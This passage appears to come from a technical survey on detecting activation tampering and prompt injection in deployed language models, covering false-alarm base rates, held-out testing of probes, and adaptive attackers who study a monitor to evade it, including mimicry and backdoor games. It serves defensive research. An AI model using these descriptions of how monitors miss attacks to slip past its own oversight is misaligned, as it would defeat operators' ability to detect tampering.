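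A large AI service could easily have a lower base rate. Suppose that it handles 10 million requests a day and that an attacker tampers with 10 of them (both figures are invented):

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision at 90% detection | Precision at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 8% | 2% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 47% | 17% |

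The last column might apply to an unseen attack, but the operator can't tell in advance which column to use because nobody has measured the detection rate for that attack.

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a request is clean. If the monitor detects 20% of tampering, a request that raises no alarm still has a 0.8 in a million chance of having been tampered with, compared with 1 in a million before the check. A vendor could truthfully advertise that more than 99.9999% of the requests its monitor passes are clean, even though 99.9999% of all requests were clean before the check.

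The table holds the detection rate fixed, but in practice a stricter threshold lowers it, most of all for unseen attacks. For example, if an attack shifts activations by 6 standard deviations, tightening a matched filter's false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million lowers detection from 99.8% to 89% when the filter has the right template. When the whitened cosine between template and attack is 0.7, detection drops from 87% to 29%. A Mahalanobis detector in 4,096 dimensions loses less in relative terms, since the shift it needs to detect half of attacks rises from about 17 standard deviations to 21.

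### What "zero false positives" shows

If a monitor's true false-alarm rate is $F$, the chance of seeing no alarms in $n$ independent clean trials is $(1-F)^n$. This falls to 5% when $F$ is about $3/n$, so a tester who sees no alarms can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

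Several of the experiments on steering detection reported no false alarms:

| Experiment | Clean trials | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate | False alarms per day at that limit, with 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | 125 | 2.4% | 240,000 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | 50 | 6% | 600,000 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3 235B | 30 | 10% | 1,000,000 |

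The true rates may be much lower than these limits. The researchers wanted to check that the models don't routinely claim to detect injections, and they ran enough trials for that, but far too few to show that a monitor is ready for a large service. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials without an alarm, or about 474,000 if one alarm occurs.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real traffic. Lederman and Mahowald's controls had "varied seeds", so they were apparently repeated runs of one prompt with different random choices. They also told the model in the prompt that half of the trials would contain an injection, and a prompt in *Latent Introspection* included the same claim. That would be untrue in a real service, and a model given a realistic base rate might answer differently.

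A summary measure can hide the same lack of data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports a sensitivity of $d' = 5.15$ for a trained steering detector, meaning the average scores of steered and clean cases are 5.15 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores were Gaussian, the detector would catch about 81% of injections at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. But that estimate depends on the shape of the distribution's far tail, where a small test has no data.

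### How many alarms people can handle

In the journal version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate half of the alarms being false. No experiments had tested this for intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would have lost faith in the system at that rate. Axelsson also mentioned old advice that burglars should try to get round an alarm during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

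Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated how many analysts are needed to check a detector's false alarms. A network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day handles about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them and an analyst can check 12 alerts an hour, the network needs about 37,000 analysts on every shift. At 12 alerts an hour per person, the hypothetical AI service would need more than 100 people working eight-hour days if its false-alarm rate were 1 in 1,000. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, one person could almost keep up. These estimates allow five minutes per alert, and checking an alarm about activations may well take longer.

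Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities, including the share of alarms that are false. In the AI service with 90% detection and 100 false alarms a day, that share is 92%, while the false-alarm rate as defined here is 0.001%. A buyer therefore needs to know which denominator a quoted rate uses.

Some unwanted alarms are correct detections of legitimate activity. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. The title comes from one analyst's estimate of the share of false alarms, but the interviews suggest that most of these were "benign triggers", meaning that the detector correctly matched a pattern that had a legitimate cause. One company sold a piece of furniture whose name matched a database command, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Authorised steering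 would similarly set off an activation monitor that had no list of authorised interventions.

Too many alarms can lead people to ignore a real one. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, in which a new $1.6 million detection system found the malware and raised an alarm. One security team passed the alarm on to another, which took no action. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had switched that feature off.

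Even attentive analysts make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed real alarms to 12 employees of a security operations centre, and 83% of their decisions were correct. Suppose analysts are 83% accurate on both true and false alarms, and receive 9 true alarms and 100 false ones in a day. They would confirm about 7 of the true alarms and 17 of the false ones, so fewer than a third of the confirmed alarms would be true.

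Rare true alarms may also make analysts less accurate. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes earlier work by Dutt and colleagues, who trained people on simulated alarms and then tested them on a set in which 32% were true. People trained with 52% true alarms found more of the real threats and wrongly accepted fewer false alarms than people trained with 12% true alarms. An operator could tamper with some test requests to keep analysts in practice. This would also measure the detection rate under live conditions, at least for the tampering methods the operator tries.

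The threshold should ultimately depend on what each kind of error costs. If a missed attack costs $c_M$ and a false alarm costs $c_F$, the expected cost per request is

$$b(1-D)\,c_M + (1-b)F\,c_F,$$

and the operator should choose the threshold that minimises it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did something similar for Google DeepMind's probes, which look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate, because real attacks are rare. Ten may sound like a lot, but with a base rate of one in a million it implies that a missed attack is about 100,000 times as costly as a false alarm. That could be right if a false alarm only triggers an automatic check, but probably not if it blocks a customer or wakes an engineer.

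### Pooling evidence across requests

The calculation so far treats each request separately, but tampering may be clustered. An intruder who controls a server can steer every request it handles, so the monitor can average its scores across requests. As in the batch test described earlier, the shift grows with the square root of the number of independent requests, so averaging 100 of them turns a shift of 0.5 standard deviations into 5. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this raises the detection rate from 0.5% to 97%.

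Pooling also reduces the number of decisions. Suppose the hypothetical service has 1,000 servers, each handling 10,000 requests a day, and the monitor tests them in blocks of 100. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million per block, it raises one false alarm every ten days. If an intruder steers one server for a whole day with a shift of 0.5 per request, about 60 of that server's 100 blocks raise an alarm, which is too many to attribute to chance.

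This is a strong reply to Axelsson's argument, but the example assumes that the monitor measures the right direction. To detect an unseen vector, the monitor should average the activations across requests and then compute the Mahalanobis distance of that average. In 4,096 dimensions, it would need about 1,150 requests to catch half of such attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which takes less than three hours on one of these servers. Averaging the requests' squared distances instead would require more than a million requests, because a shift of 0.5 raises the squared distance by only 0.25 on average, compared with a normal standard deviation of about 90.

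Requests to a server may also not be independent, for example when many come from one customer and share the same long instructions. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.05, averaging 100 requests turns a shift of 0.5 standard deviations into only about 2, and averaging more requests can't raise it above 2.24. The detection rate in the example then falls from 97% to about 15%.

If the operator assigned requests to servers at random, it could compare each server with the others over the same period, which would cancel out traffic changes that affect them all. This comparison would miss an attacker who steers every server equally. Pooling does little to catch someone who tampers with ten requests scattered among ten million, because the clean requests dilute the signal.

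### Tokens, requests and servers

A false-alarm rate means little without its unit. Axelsson counted audit records, while Erbacher arrived at an enormous staffing figure by treating every packet as a separate case. For a language model, the smallest natural unit is the token. If a monitor tests each token independently with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it will raise an alarm on about 5.8% of clean 6,000-token requests.

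Kramár and colleagues' results show how much the method of combining tokens matters in practice. They trained their probes on short inputs and also tested them on very long ones, with an average of more than 900,000 tokens in the harmless examples:

| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms, short ordinary inputs | False alarms, long ordinary inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
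| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Highest single-token scores | 1.12% | 82% | 0% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3% |

A probe that uses the highest token score is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long input, because more tokens could mislead it. Averaging over the whole input dilutes the signal from a short attack. Averaging over short stretches works much better than either. The method of combining token scores doesn't explain all of the difference, because the probes also differ in other ways and another version that used the highest scores had a false-alarm rate of 8% on long inputs. Even the best of these false-alarm rates are hundreds of times higher than 1 in 100,000. Evaluations of activation monitors should likewise report false-alarm rates separately for short and long requests.

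Running several tests at once raises the overall false-alarm rate in the same way. A monitor that tests 1,000 servers every minute makes 1.44 million decisions a day. Limiting false alarms to one every ten days requires a false-alarm rate of about 7 in 100 million per decision. Pooling requests makes detection practical at that rate if the scores are Gaussian. With a shift of 0.5 per request, catching half of the attacks takes about 111 requests per decision, compared with 38 at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000.

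### Passing suspicious cases to a costlier check

A monitor that uses little compute can be allowed a much higher false-alarm rate if its alarms only trigger another check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, built to stop jailbreaks. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model answers. The system smooths the probe's scores over tokens so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. When the score is high enough, the system sends the conversation to a separate language model and combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

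Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The system needed about 40 times less computation than a single language model that checked every conversation. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which came from a sample of 5,000 conversations. However, their results table lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for the earlier type of system and 0.036% for a version without the probe. The clearest benefit of the probe is therefore less computation rather than fewer refusals.

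With 10 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals a day. That may be acceptable for automatic refusals, some of which are correct, but it would be far too many for analysts to investigate as possible break-ins.

For tampering, the second check could be a trusted recomputation. Consider an attack that shifts a probe's score by only 1.8 standard deviations. The probe catches 10% of such attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but 58% if it can send 5.5% of traffic for recomputation. On the hypothetical service, that is about 550,000 requests a day, including about six of the ten tampered ones. If recomputation catches all six and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises five or six false alarms a day, so about half of its alarms are true.

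Recomputing every request would catch all ten, but it would produce about 100 false alarms and use 71–83% as much compute as serving the requests. Recomputing only the flagged ones uses about 4–5% as much. The calculation assumes the two checks make mistakes independently. This is probably close to true for a probe and a recomputation, because unusual content can confuse the probe but should appear in both copies of the activations. Two probes on neighbouring layers would often be wrong about the same requests, so the second would remove fewer false alarms.

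Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends only the cases in between to a language model. With the language model checking about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. A tampering monitor could stop an answer when the score passes the upper threshold, without waiting for the recomputation.

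### Keeping the threshold valid

A threshold depends on the distribution of clean scores, which changes when the operator updates the model. A probe like Cunningham and colleagues' reads one model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe or at least a new calibration. Small changes matter because the threshold lies far out in the tail. If clean scores are Gaussian and the threshold allows 1 false alarm in 100,000, raising the average score by one standard deviation makes false alarms about 55 times as common. The hypothetical service's false alarms would rise from 100 a day to about 5,500. A fall in the average would be harder to notice because it reduces both false alarms and detections.

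Detectors that cover many dimensions are especially sensitive to small changes in activations. If an update raises the standard deviation of activations by 1% in every direction, the false-alarm rate of a Mahalanobis detector in 4,096 dimensions rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. Changes to the serving software or the mix of customers could also raise the rate, even if the weights stay the same.

The people who watch the alarms also need to know about such changes. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a surge of unusual network traffic that even the networking team couldn't explain. The traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told them about.

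After each update, the operator should collect new clean scores and check the threshold before relying on it. Checking a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 requests, which a service with 10 million requests a day receives in about 43 minutes. Those requests should run on a trusted machine, in case an intruder is already tampering with the live servers.

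## Testing on kinds of attack kept out of training

A valid threshold limits false alarms, but the operator still needs to know how many unseen attacks the monitor will catch at that threshold. The usual way to estimate this is to leave a known attack out of training and then test the monitor on it. The DARPA evaluations separated old attacks from new ones for the same reason.

### The protocol

1. Group the attacks into families by mechanism. Two vectors computed by the same subtraction belong together, even if one represents "bread" and the other "death".
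2. Remove one whole family from everything that shapes the monitor, including the training examples, the choice of layer and the threshold.
3. Set the threshold on clean data that played no part in training, then measure the actual false-alarm rate on a further clean set.
4. Measure the detection rate on the removed family.
5. Put that family back, remove the next one and retrain from scratch. Repeat for every family.
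6. Report the detection rate for each family and the worst one, as well as the average.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. If a designer tries ten layers and keeps the one that works best on the removed family, that family has influenced the monitor even though none of its examples were in the training data.

A good average can hide a family that the monitor misses almost completely, as in this invented example:

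| Family left out of training | Test cases | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors from a difference of averages | 400 | 392 | 98% |
| Vectors from classifier weights | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Cache entries from another topic | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Flipped bits | 100 | 88 | 88% |
| Vectors from PCA | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| All | 1,000 | 902 | 90% |

Giving each family equal weight lowers the average detection rate to 75%. But if an attacker discovers that PCA vectors are rarely detected and uses only those, the rate falls to 4%.

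Real averages can also hide poor detection of one kind of attack. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, trained monitors to detect attacks that unfold over several turns of a conversation. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the overall detection rate was 89.4%. The rate was 95.5% on synthetic attacks and 100% on the SafeDialBench benchmark, but only 55.3% on attacks from real chats, which made up 166 of the 963 attacks in the test.

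Averages can also hide harm from a change to the monitor. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message and applied the probe there. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to read the message carefully changed the probe's average AUROC by less than 0.005, because gains on some datasets offset a fall from 0.83 to 0.63 on another.

### Why held-out tests give different results

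Most held-out tests of monitors that read a model's internal state use hostile prompts. Results range from perfect transfer to complete failure, largely because the tests differ widely in what they keep out of training.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, detect prompt injection from attention. For each attention head, they add up the attention that the last token of the input pays to the operator's instructions, $S_{\text{ins}}$, and to the data the model is meant to process, $S_{\text{data}}$. They then compute

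$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}}}.$$

A command hidden in the data draws some heads' attention away from the instructions, which lowers $\rho$. A linear probe combines the $\rho$ values from about ten heads. The researchers trained a separate probe on each of six types of injection and tested it on all six, using Qwen3 8B with four combinations of task and prompt template. The AUROC was 1.000 for every pair of training and test types.

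This apparently perfect generalisation is across six very similar types of attack. In the templates, the injection comes after the data and instructs the model to reply with exactly one given text. All six types draw that text from the same list of 98 strings and end with the same request to output nothing else. One type combines three of the others. Under the first step of the protocol, the six types probably count as one family with six wordings.

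Another detector's results also suggest the test was easy. Attention Tracker, which measures whether attention moves away from the original instruction, scored 1.000 on all six models that Qin and colleagues tested. Gupta and Tembey (*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, 2026) adapted it to a more varied set of 2,000 attacks per model, including some that were strengthened after failing. It scored 0.79 on Qwen3.6 35B and 0.71 on Gemma 4 26B. The two studies also used different models, so the attacks may not explain the whole gap.

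Kulkarni held out whole sources of data. The monitor reads an activation at the end of each user turn, adds five numbers that describe how activations have moved between turns, and classifies the result with decision trees. Its training data consisted of 1,125 conversations written by a language model, 1,200 real chats from a collection called LMSYS-Chat-1M and 300 conversations from SafeDialBench. The ranges below are across four models:

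| Source left out of training | Detection rate on that source | False-alarm rate on that source |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic conversations | 18–55% | 12–48% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 100% | 100% |
| SafeDialBench | 0% | Not defined (no harmless conversations) |
| None (tested on all three) | 85–89% | 2–4% |

Kulkarni concludes that each source contains a distinct kind of attack. The attacks do differ, with the first hostile turn coming on average 26% of the way through the real conversations and 81% of the way through the synthetic ones. But removing a source from training also removes its harmless conversations. Without the real conversations, the monitor's only harmless examples were synthetic, and it flagged every real conversation it was given.

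The detection rate on SafeDialBench was at least 99.5% when the collection was in the training data and zero when it was left out. This result has a similar problem, because every SafeDialBench conversation is an attack, so a classifier could get it just by recognising the collection. To test whether a classifier is detecting attacks or recognising their source, researchers could remove a source's attacks from training but keep harmless conversations in the same style.

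*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) tested AMS, a tool that looks for altered safety training by measuring how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie in a model's activations. Such alterations change the model's weights, so they are not activation tampering. The test held out one model at a time and set thresholds on the others. AMS classified 10 of 14 model configurations correctly, but with so small a sample, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%.

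Leaving out one model is also different from leaving out one kind of alteration, and the paper found four kinds. In the first, models had lost most of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. In the second and third, the direction associated with refusal had rotated, either with or without a loss of separation. In the fourth, fine-tuning had changed the behaviour but left both measurements intact. One such model complied with 97% of harmful requests even though its separation was 5.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.5–1.4 for models without safety training. No threshold on these measurements could reliably catch the fourth kind, which can't be seen from the overall accuracy of 71%.

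### Whether the signal tracks presence or effect

Two monitors can also rank differently because they detect different things. Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on the same inputs, with 1,000 harmless controls. They separated attacks that the model followed from attacks that it ignored. Each cell gives the AUROC for successful attacks, then for unsuccessful ones:

| Signal | Qwen3.6 35B | Gemma 4 26B |
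|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker: attention leaving the original instruction | 0.95 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.64 |
| Exposure probe: whether the model has just read an injection | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.62 |
| Role Confusion: how much the injected text resembles a system message internally | 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| PIShield: a probe trained on clean and injected prompts | 0.64 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.98 |
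| J-lens: words the model's activations make available for its answer | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.79 |

The first three signals separated successful attacks better on both models, and the last two separated unsuccessful ones better. Gupta and Tembey suggest that signals closer to where the model forms its answer carry more information about whether an attack succeeds. For example, a model has to use the injected text to follow it, and Attention Tracker measures something close to that use.

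PIShield had the highest overall AUROC on Gemma, at 0.94. But on Qwen it was the worst of the five at detecting the attacks that worked. A test of activation tampering should therefore record whether each change altered the model's answer, and report the detection rate separately for those that altered it.

### When a probe learns the dataset

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, which may have little to do with the attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on malicious and harmless prompts from 17 datasets. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so any feature that identified one of them also predicted the label. A separate classifier identified the dataset from a prompt's raw activations 89% of the time.

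On Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points, and standard remedies such as reweighting the examples did not eliminate the drop.

Holding out one jailbreak dataset doesn't hold out the whole attack family, because other jailbreak datasets stay in training. According to Fomin, *Get my drift?* (2024), an earlier study of activation probes for prompt injection, kept some types of attack out of training but used the same underlying datasets for training and testing. A strong test uses attack types and datasets that were both kept out of training.

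One quick check is to test whether the probe can distinguish two collections of harmless prompts. A probe that responds only to attacks should have an AUROC near 0.5. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports this check for two probes on Vicuna 7B, an older open-weight model. The middle-layer probe scored 0.79 and the early-layer probe scored 0.87. The early-layer probe had an AUROC of only 0.64 on harmful versus harmless prompts, so it was better at telling the harmless collections apart than at its intended task.

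A threshold set on one collection of prompts can block a much larger share of another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions. At that threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark.

Another check tests how well a classifier does without any access to the model, much like Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) gave a classifier only seven numbers describing position in the conversation and the length of its text. It reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 in the standard test, close to the 0.97–1.00 of real probes. The standard test takes its harmless examples from other moments in attacked conversations, so they differ from the attacks in position and length.

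Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with two harmless cases at the same point in the conversation. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" has the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. Adding such cases to the training data made a large difference. The table gives the share of cases that the probes flagged at their default threshold, as medians over six models:

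| Case | Familiar applications, standard training | Familiar applications, with matched cases | New applications, standard training | New applications, with matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Attacks in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In new applications, the improved probe also missed more plain-text attacks, partly because its scores were lower there. For a fairer comparison, each probe's threshold can be set to flag 1% of normal traffic in the training applications. The two probes then caught 82% and 80% of the attacks that had fooled the model, so the matched cases had no clear effect on detection.

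For activation tampering, a clean twin is an untampered run with the same prompt and random seed. A suitable look-alike is a run through the tampering code with the strength $\alpha$ set to zero, so the code runs but adds nothing to the activations. If the monitor raises more alarms on these zero-strength runs than on ordinary ones, it has learned to detect the tampering code itself.

### Related families, layers and thresholds

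Information from training can leak into the test when a held-out attack family nearly duplicates a training family. Fomin merged the Gandalf and Mosscap datasets because they use identical system prompts about protecting a password. *Latent Undertow* (2026), which tests probes on 29 datasets, merges the same pair. For injected vectors, a designer can measure the whitened cosine between each test vector and its nearest training vector, then plot detection against it. If every test vector is close to a training vector, the test provides little evidence about how well the monitor detects new directions. For hostile prompts, a designer can search for phrases and templates that appear in both the training and test sets.

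The best layer and token position may also change from one attack family to the next. In Fomin's tests on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, reading the last token before the model's answer gave 65% accuracy on the HarmBench dataset, while reading the last token of the user's message gave 43%. On the LLMail dataset, the last token before the answer gave 29% and the last token of the user's message gave 71%. Kulkarni's choice of layer made a difference of less than 1.2 points, so the problem doesn't affect every design.

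Ordinary validation data may not help a designer choose which layer to probe. Kale and Vishwanath set aside 20% of their training data to select a layer, but the probes scored close to 1.0 at most layers. A better method is to repeat the held-out test inside the training set. With five families of attack, for example, the designer reserves one for the final test, holds out each of the other four in turn, and picks the layer whose lowest score across those four tests is highest. For steering, the test should also vary the layer where the injection happens.

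A detector's threshold can be harder to transfer to a new model than its choice of layers. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) built a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. They chose its layers and other settings on two models, then applied them to a third, Gemma 4 E2B, using reference activations from Gemma. With the original threshold, the F1 score was 0.62 for text and 0.68 for images. Resetting only the threshold raised these scores to 0.79 and 0.98.

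A threshold can also miss its target false-alarm rate on the same model. Azov and colleagues chose thresholds with a rate of at most 0.1% on validation data, but on Phi 3.5 the rate on the final test text was 0.5%. The protocol therefore measures the false-alarm rate again on a second clean set, which should resemble the traffic the monitor will face.

Errors in the test code can undermine any of these results. Mitra (2026) reported in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* that a probe nearly eliminated one type of jailbreak, but added a note in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code had left the experimental results unsupported. One basic check is to shuffle the training labels and repeat the whole test. The AUROC should fall to about 0.5, and a much higher value suggests a leak or a bug.

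### What a passed test supports

Passing the test shows that a monitor can catch attack families like the ones tested. The relevant sample size is the number of families, however many cases each one contains. If a monitor catches all six families in a test, it could still miss up to 39% of the families attackers might use, at 95% confidence, even if the six were a random sample of them. They won't be a random sample, because researchers test the attacks they know how to build.

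A vendor could reasonably claim that "at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on this service's traffic, the monitor detected at least 80% of cases in each of five attack families left out of training in turn, all of which added a vector to the residual stream". Shortening this to "detects unseen attacks" would drop the information a buyer most needs. A failed test supports a firmer conclusion than a passed one, because a single missed family disproves a general claim.

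### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have run this protocol across different mechanisms of activation tampering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's transfer test varied how they computed the vectors, but every attack still injected a vector. A more demanding experiment would cover three mechanisms:

- **Vector injection**, with vectors from several methods, including random ones, at different layers and strengths.
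- **Changes to cached state**, such as replacing entries with ones from another topic or borrowing a block from another request.
- **Faults**, such as flipped bits in activations or in the cache.

The researchers would train a monitor on two of the three mechanisms and test it on the third, repeating this until they had held out each mechanism once. They would also hold out one variant at a time within each mechanism, to see whether the monitor fails on small changes or only on large ones. All the tests would use the same model and prompts, and each tampered run would have a matching run without tampering.

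A threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% should raise about 100 alarms on 100,000 fresh clean requests, which is enough to check the rate to within about 20%. With 1,000 tampered cases per variant, the margin of error on a detection rate is at most about three percentage points. Faults would need the most computation. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's simulation, a flipped bit changed only about 0.5% of correct answers, so finding 1,000 changed answers could take around 200,000 runs.

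The experiment should compare a trained probe with an anomaly detector trained only on clean data, using a trusted recomputation as a control. The recomputation should catch all but the smallest changes, so if it misses large ones, either it or the tampering code probably isn't working.

Borrowed cache entries, as in BlockJack, will probably be the hardest case for a probe trained on vectors and faults. If the probe does detect them, the researchers should first check whether the borrowed entries came from longer prompts than the originals.

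## Testing against an attacker who knows the monitor

A held-out test measures how well a monitor catches attacks designed without it in mind. A determined attacker will search for an attack that the monitor misses, so a good result on held-out attacks is weak evidence that the monitor will work once attackers have studied it.

Suppose a monitor has an independent 95% chance of catching each new attack variant. An attacker with a private copy of the monitor can test 100 variants on it, with a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that gets past. An attacker without a copy has to test variants on the live service, and will set off an average of 19 alarms before the first success. The same detection rate therefore makes the monitor nearly useless against an attacker who has a copy, but quite good against one who doesn't.

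Adaptive attackers have defeated activation probes in published tests. In one test, Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary prompts but blocked none of the attacks.

### Mimicry

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) used the name "mimicry attacks" for attacks that imitate normal behaviour closely enough for an anomaly detector to accept them. The detector they studied, pH, learns the short sequences of requests that a program normally makes to the operating system and looks for unfamiliar ones. They found a version of a known attack on a file server in which every sequence already appeared in the record of normal behaviour. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because there were no mismatches to detect. Wagner and Soto tested only one attack on one program, and they checked the sequence against a similar detector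 instead of attacking a live machine.

An anomaly detector can catch an attack only if the attack has to be abnormal in something the detector measures. pH recorded which requests a program made but not their details, such as which file it opened. Wagner and Soto recommend recording those details too, and keeping the profile of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. For activations, this advice favours separate profiles for each language or task, because more tampered activations could fall within one broad profile.

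They also argue that designers should assume the attacker knows how the detector works and can estimate its normal profile from similar machines. Anyone can estimate the mean and covariance of an open-weight model's activations by running public prompts through it. A closed model is harder to study from outside, but an intruder who can write to its activations can probably read them too.

### Why robust detection is hard

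An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that flagging such inputs is not much easier than labelling them correctly, though many researchers had expected it to be.

Suppose that a detector either labels an input or rejects it. It labels a clean input $x$ correctly, and it never gives a wrong label to anything within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. From this detector, one can build a classifier that labels everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$ correctly:

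1. Run the detector on the possibly altered input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within $\varepsilon/2$ for any point that it accepts, and use that point's label.

The search always finds something, because $x$ itself is close enough. Whatever it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$, so the label is correct.

On a real network the search would take far too long, so the classifier is not practical. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. The theorem is therefore a useful check on ambitious claims. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One implied 75% accuracy under attack in a setting where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested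 only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

The argument applies to small changes in activations if we treat the activation at one layer as the input and the model's untampered answer as the label. If a monitor could flag every change up to a given size that alters the answer, it would be possible, in principle, to recover the untampered answer after any change up to half that size. A claim to have built such a monitor deserves suspicion if no known defence can recover answers after changes that large.

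The theorem doesn't cover changes whose size has no proper distance measure, and Tramèr leaves open whether random choices by the defender help. The theorem also assumes the detector receives only the altered input. A trusted recomputation also uses the original prompt, so it can detect the tampering and supply the right answer.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study attackers who can submit any input, when both attacker and defender have limited computing power. They prove that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all sufficiently small defenders or a defence that withstands all sufficiently small attackers. The winning side needs roughly the square of the other's resources. The result doesn't fully extend to text generation, where many answers can be valid. Under cryptographic assumptions,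 they construct a generative task that has neither such an attack nor such a defence when the winning side's resource advantage must be somewhat smaller. On that task, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can outperform any fixed, published model.

### A game the defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse a game about backdoors. The defender's task resembles a monitor's, since it has to judge a single case while the model is running, against an attacker who knows its method:

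1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function $f^*$, which differs from $f$ at the trigger but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each half of the time, and has to tell which.

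The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing it could make the two cases look identical, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can use. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The highest confidence a defender can guarantee is

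$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender therefore wins almost every time if the backdoor affects a much smaller share of inputs than $1/\mathrm{VC}$.

A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because of how the defender checks an input. The defender learns a new function from a limited sample of the suspect function's outputs and uses it to predict the output for that input. It repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. A rare backdoor seldom shows up in the samples, so the vote usually gives the clean output, which differs from the suspect function's output when the input triggers the backdoor.

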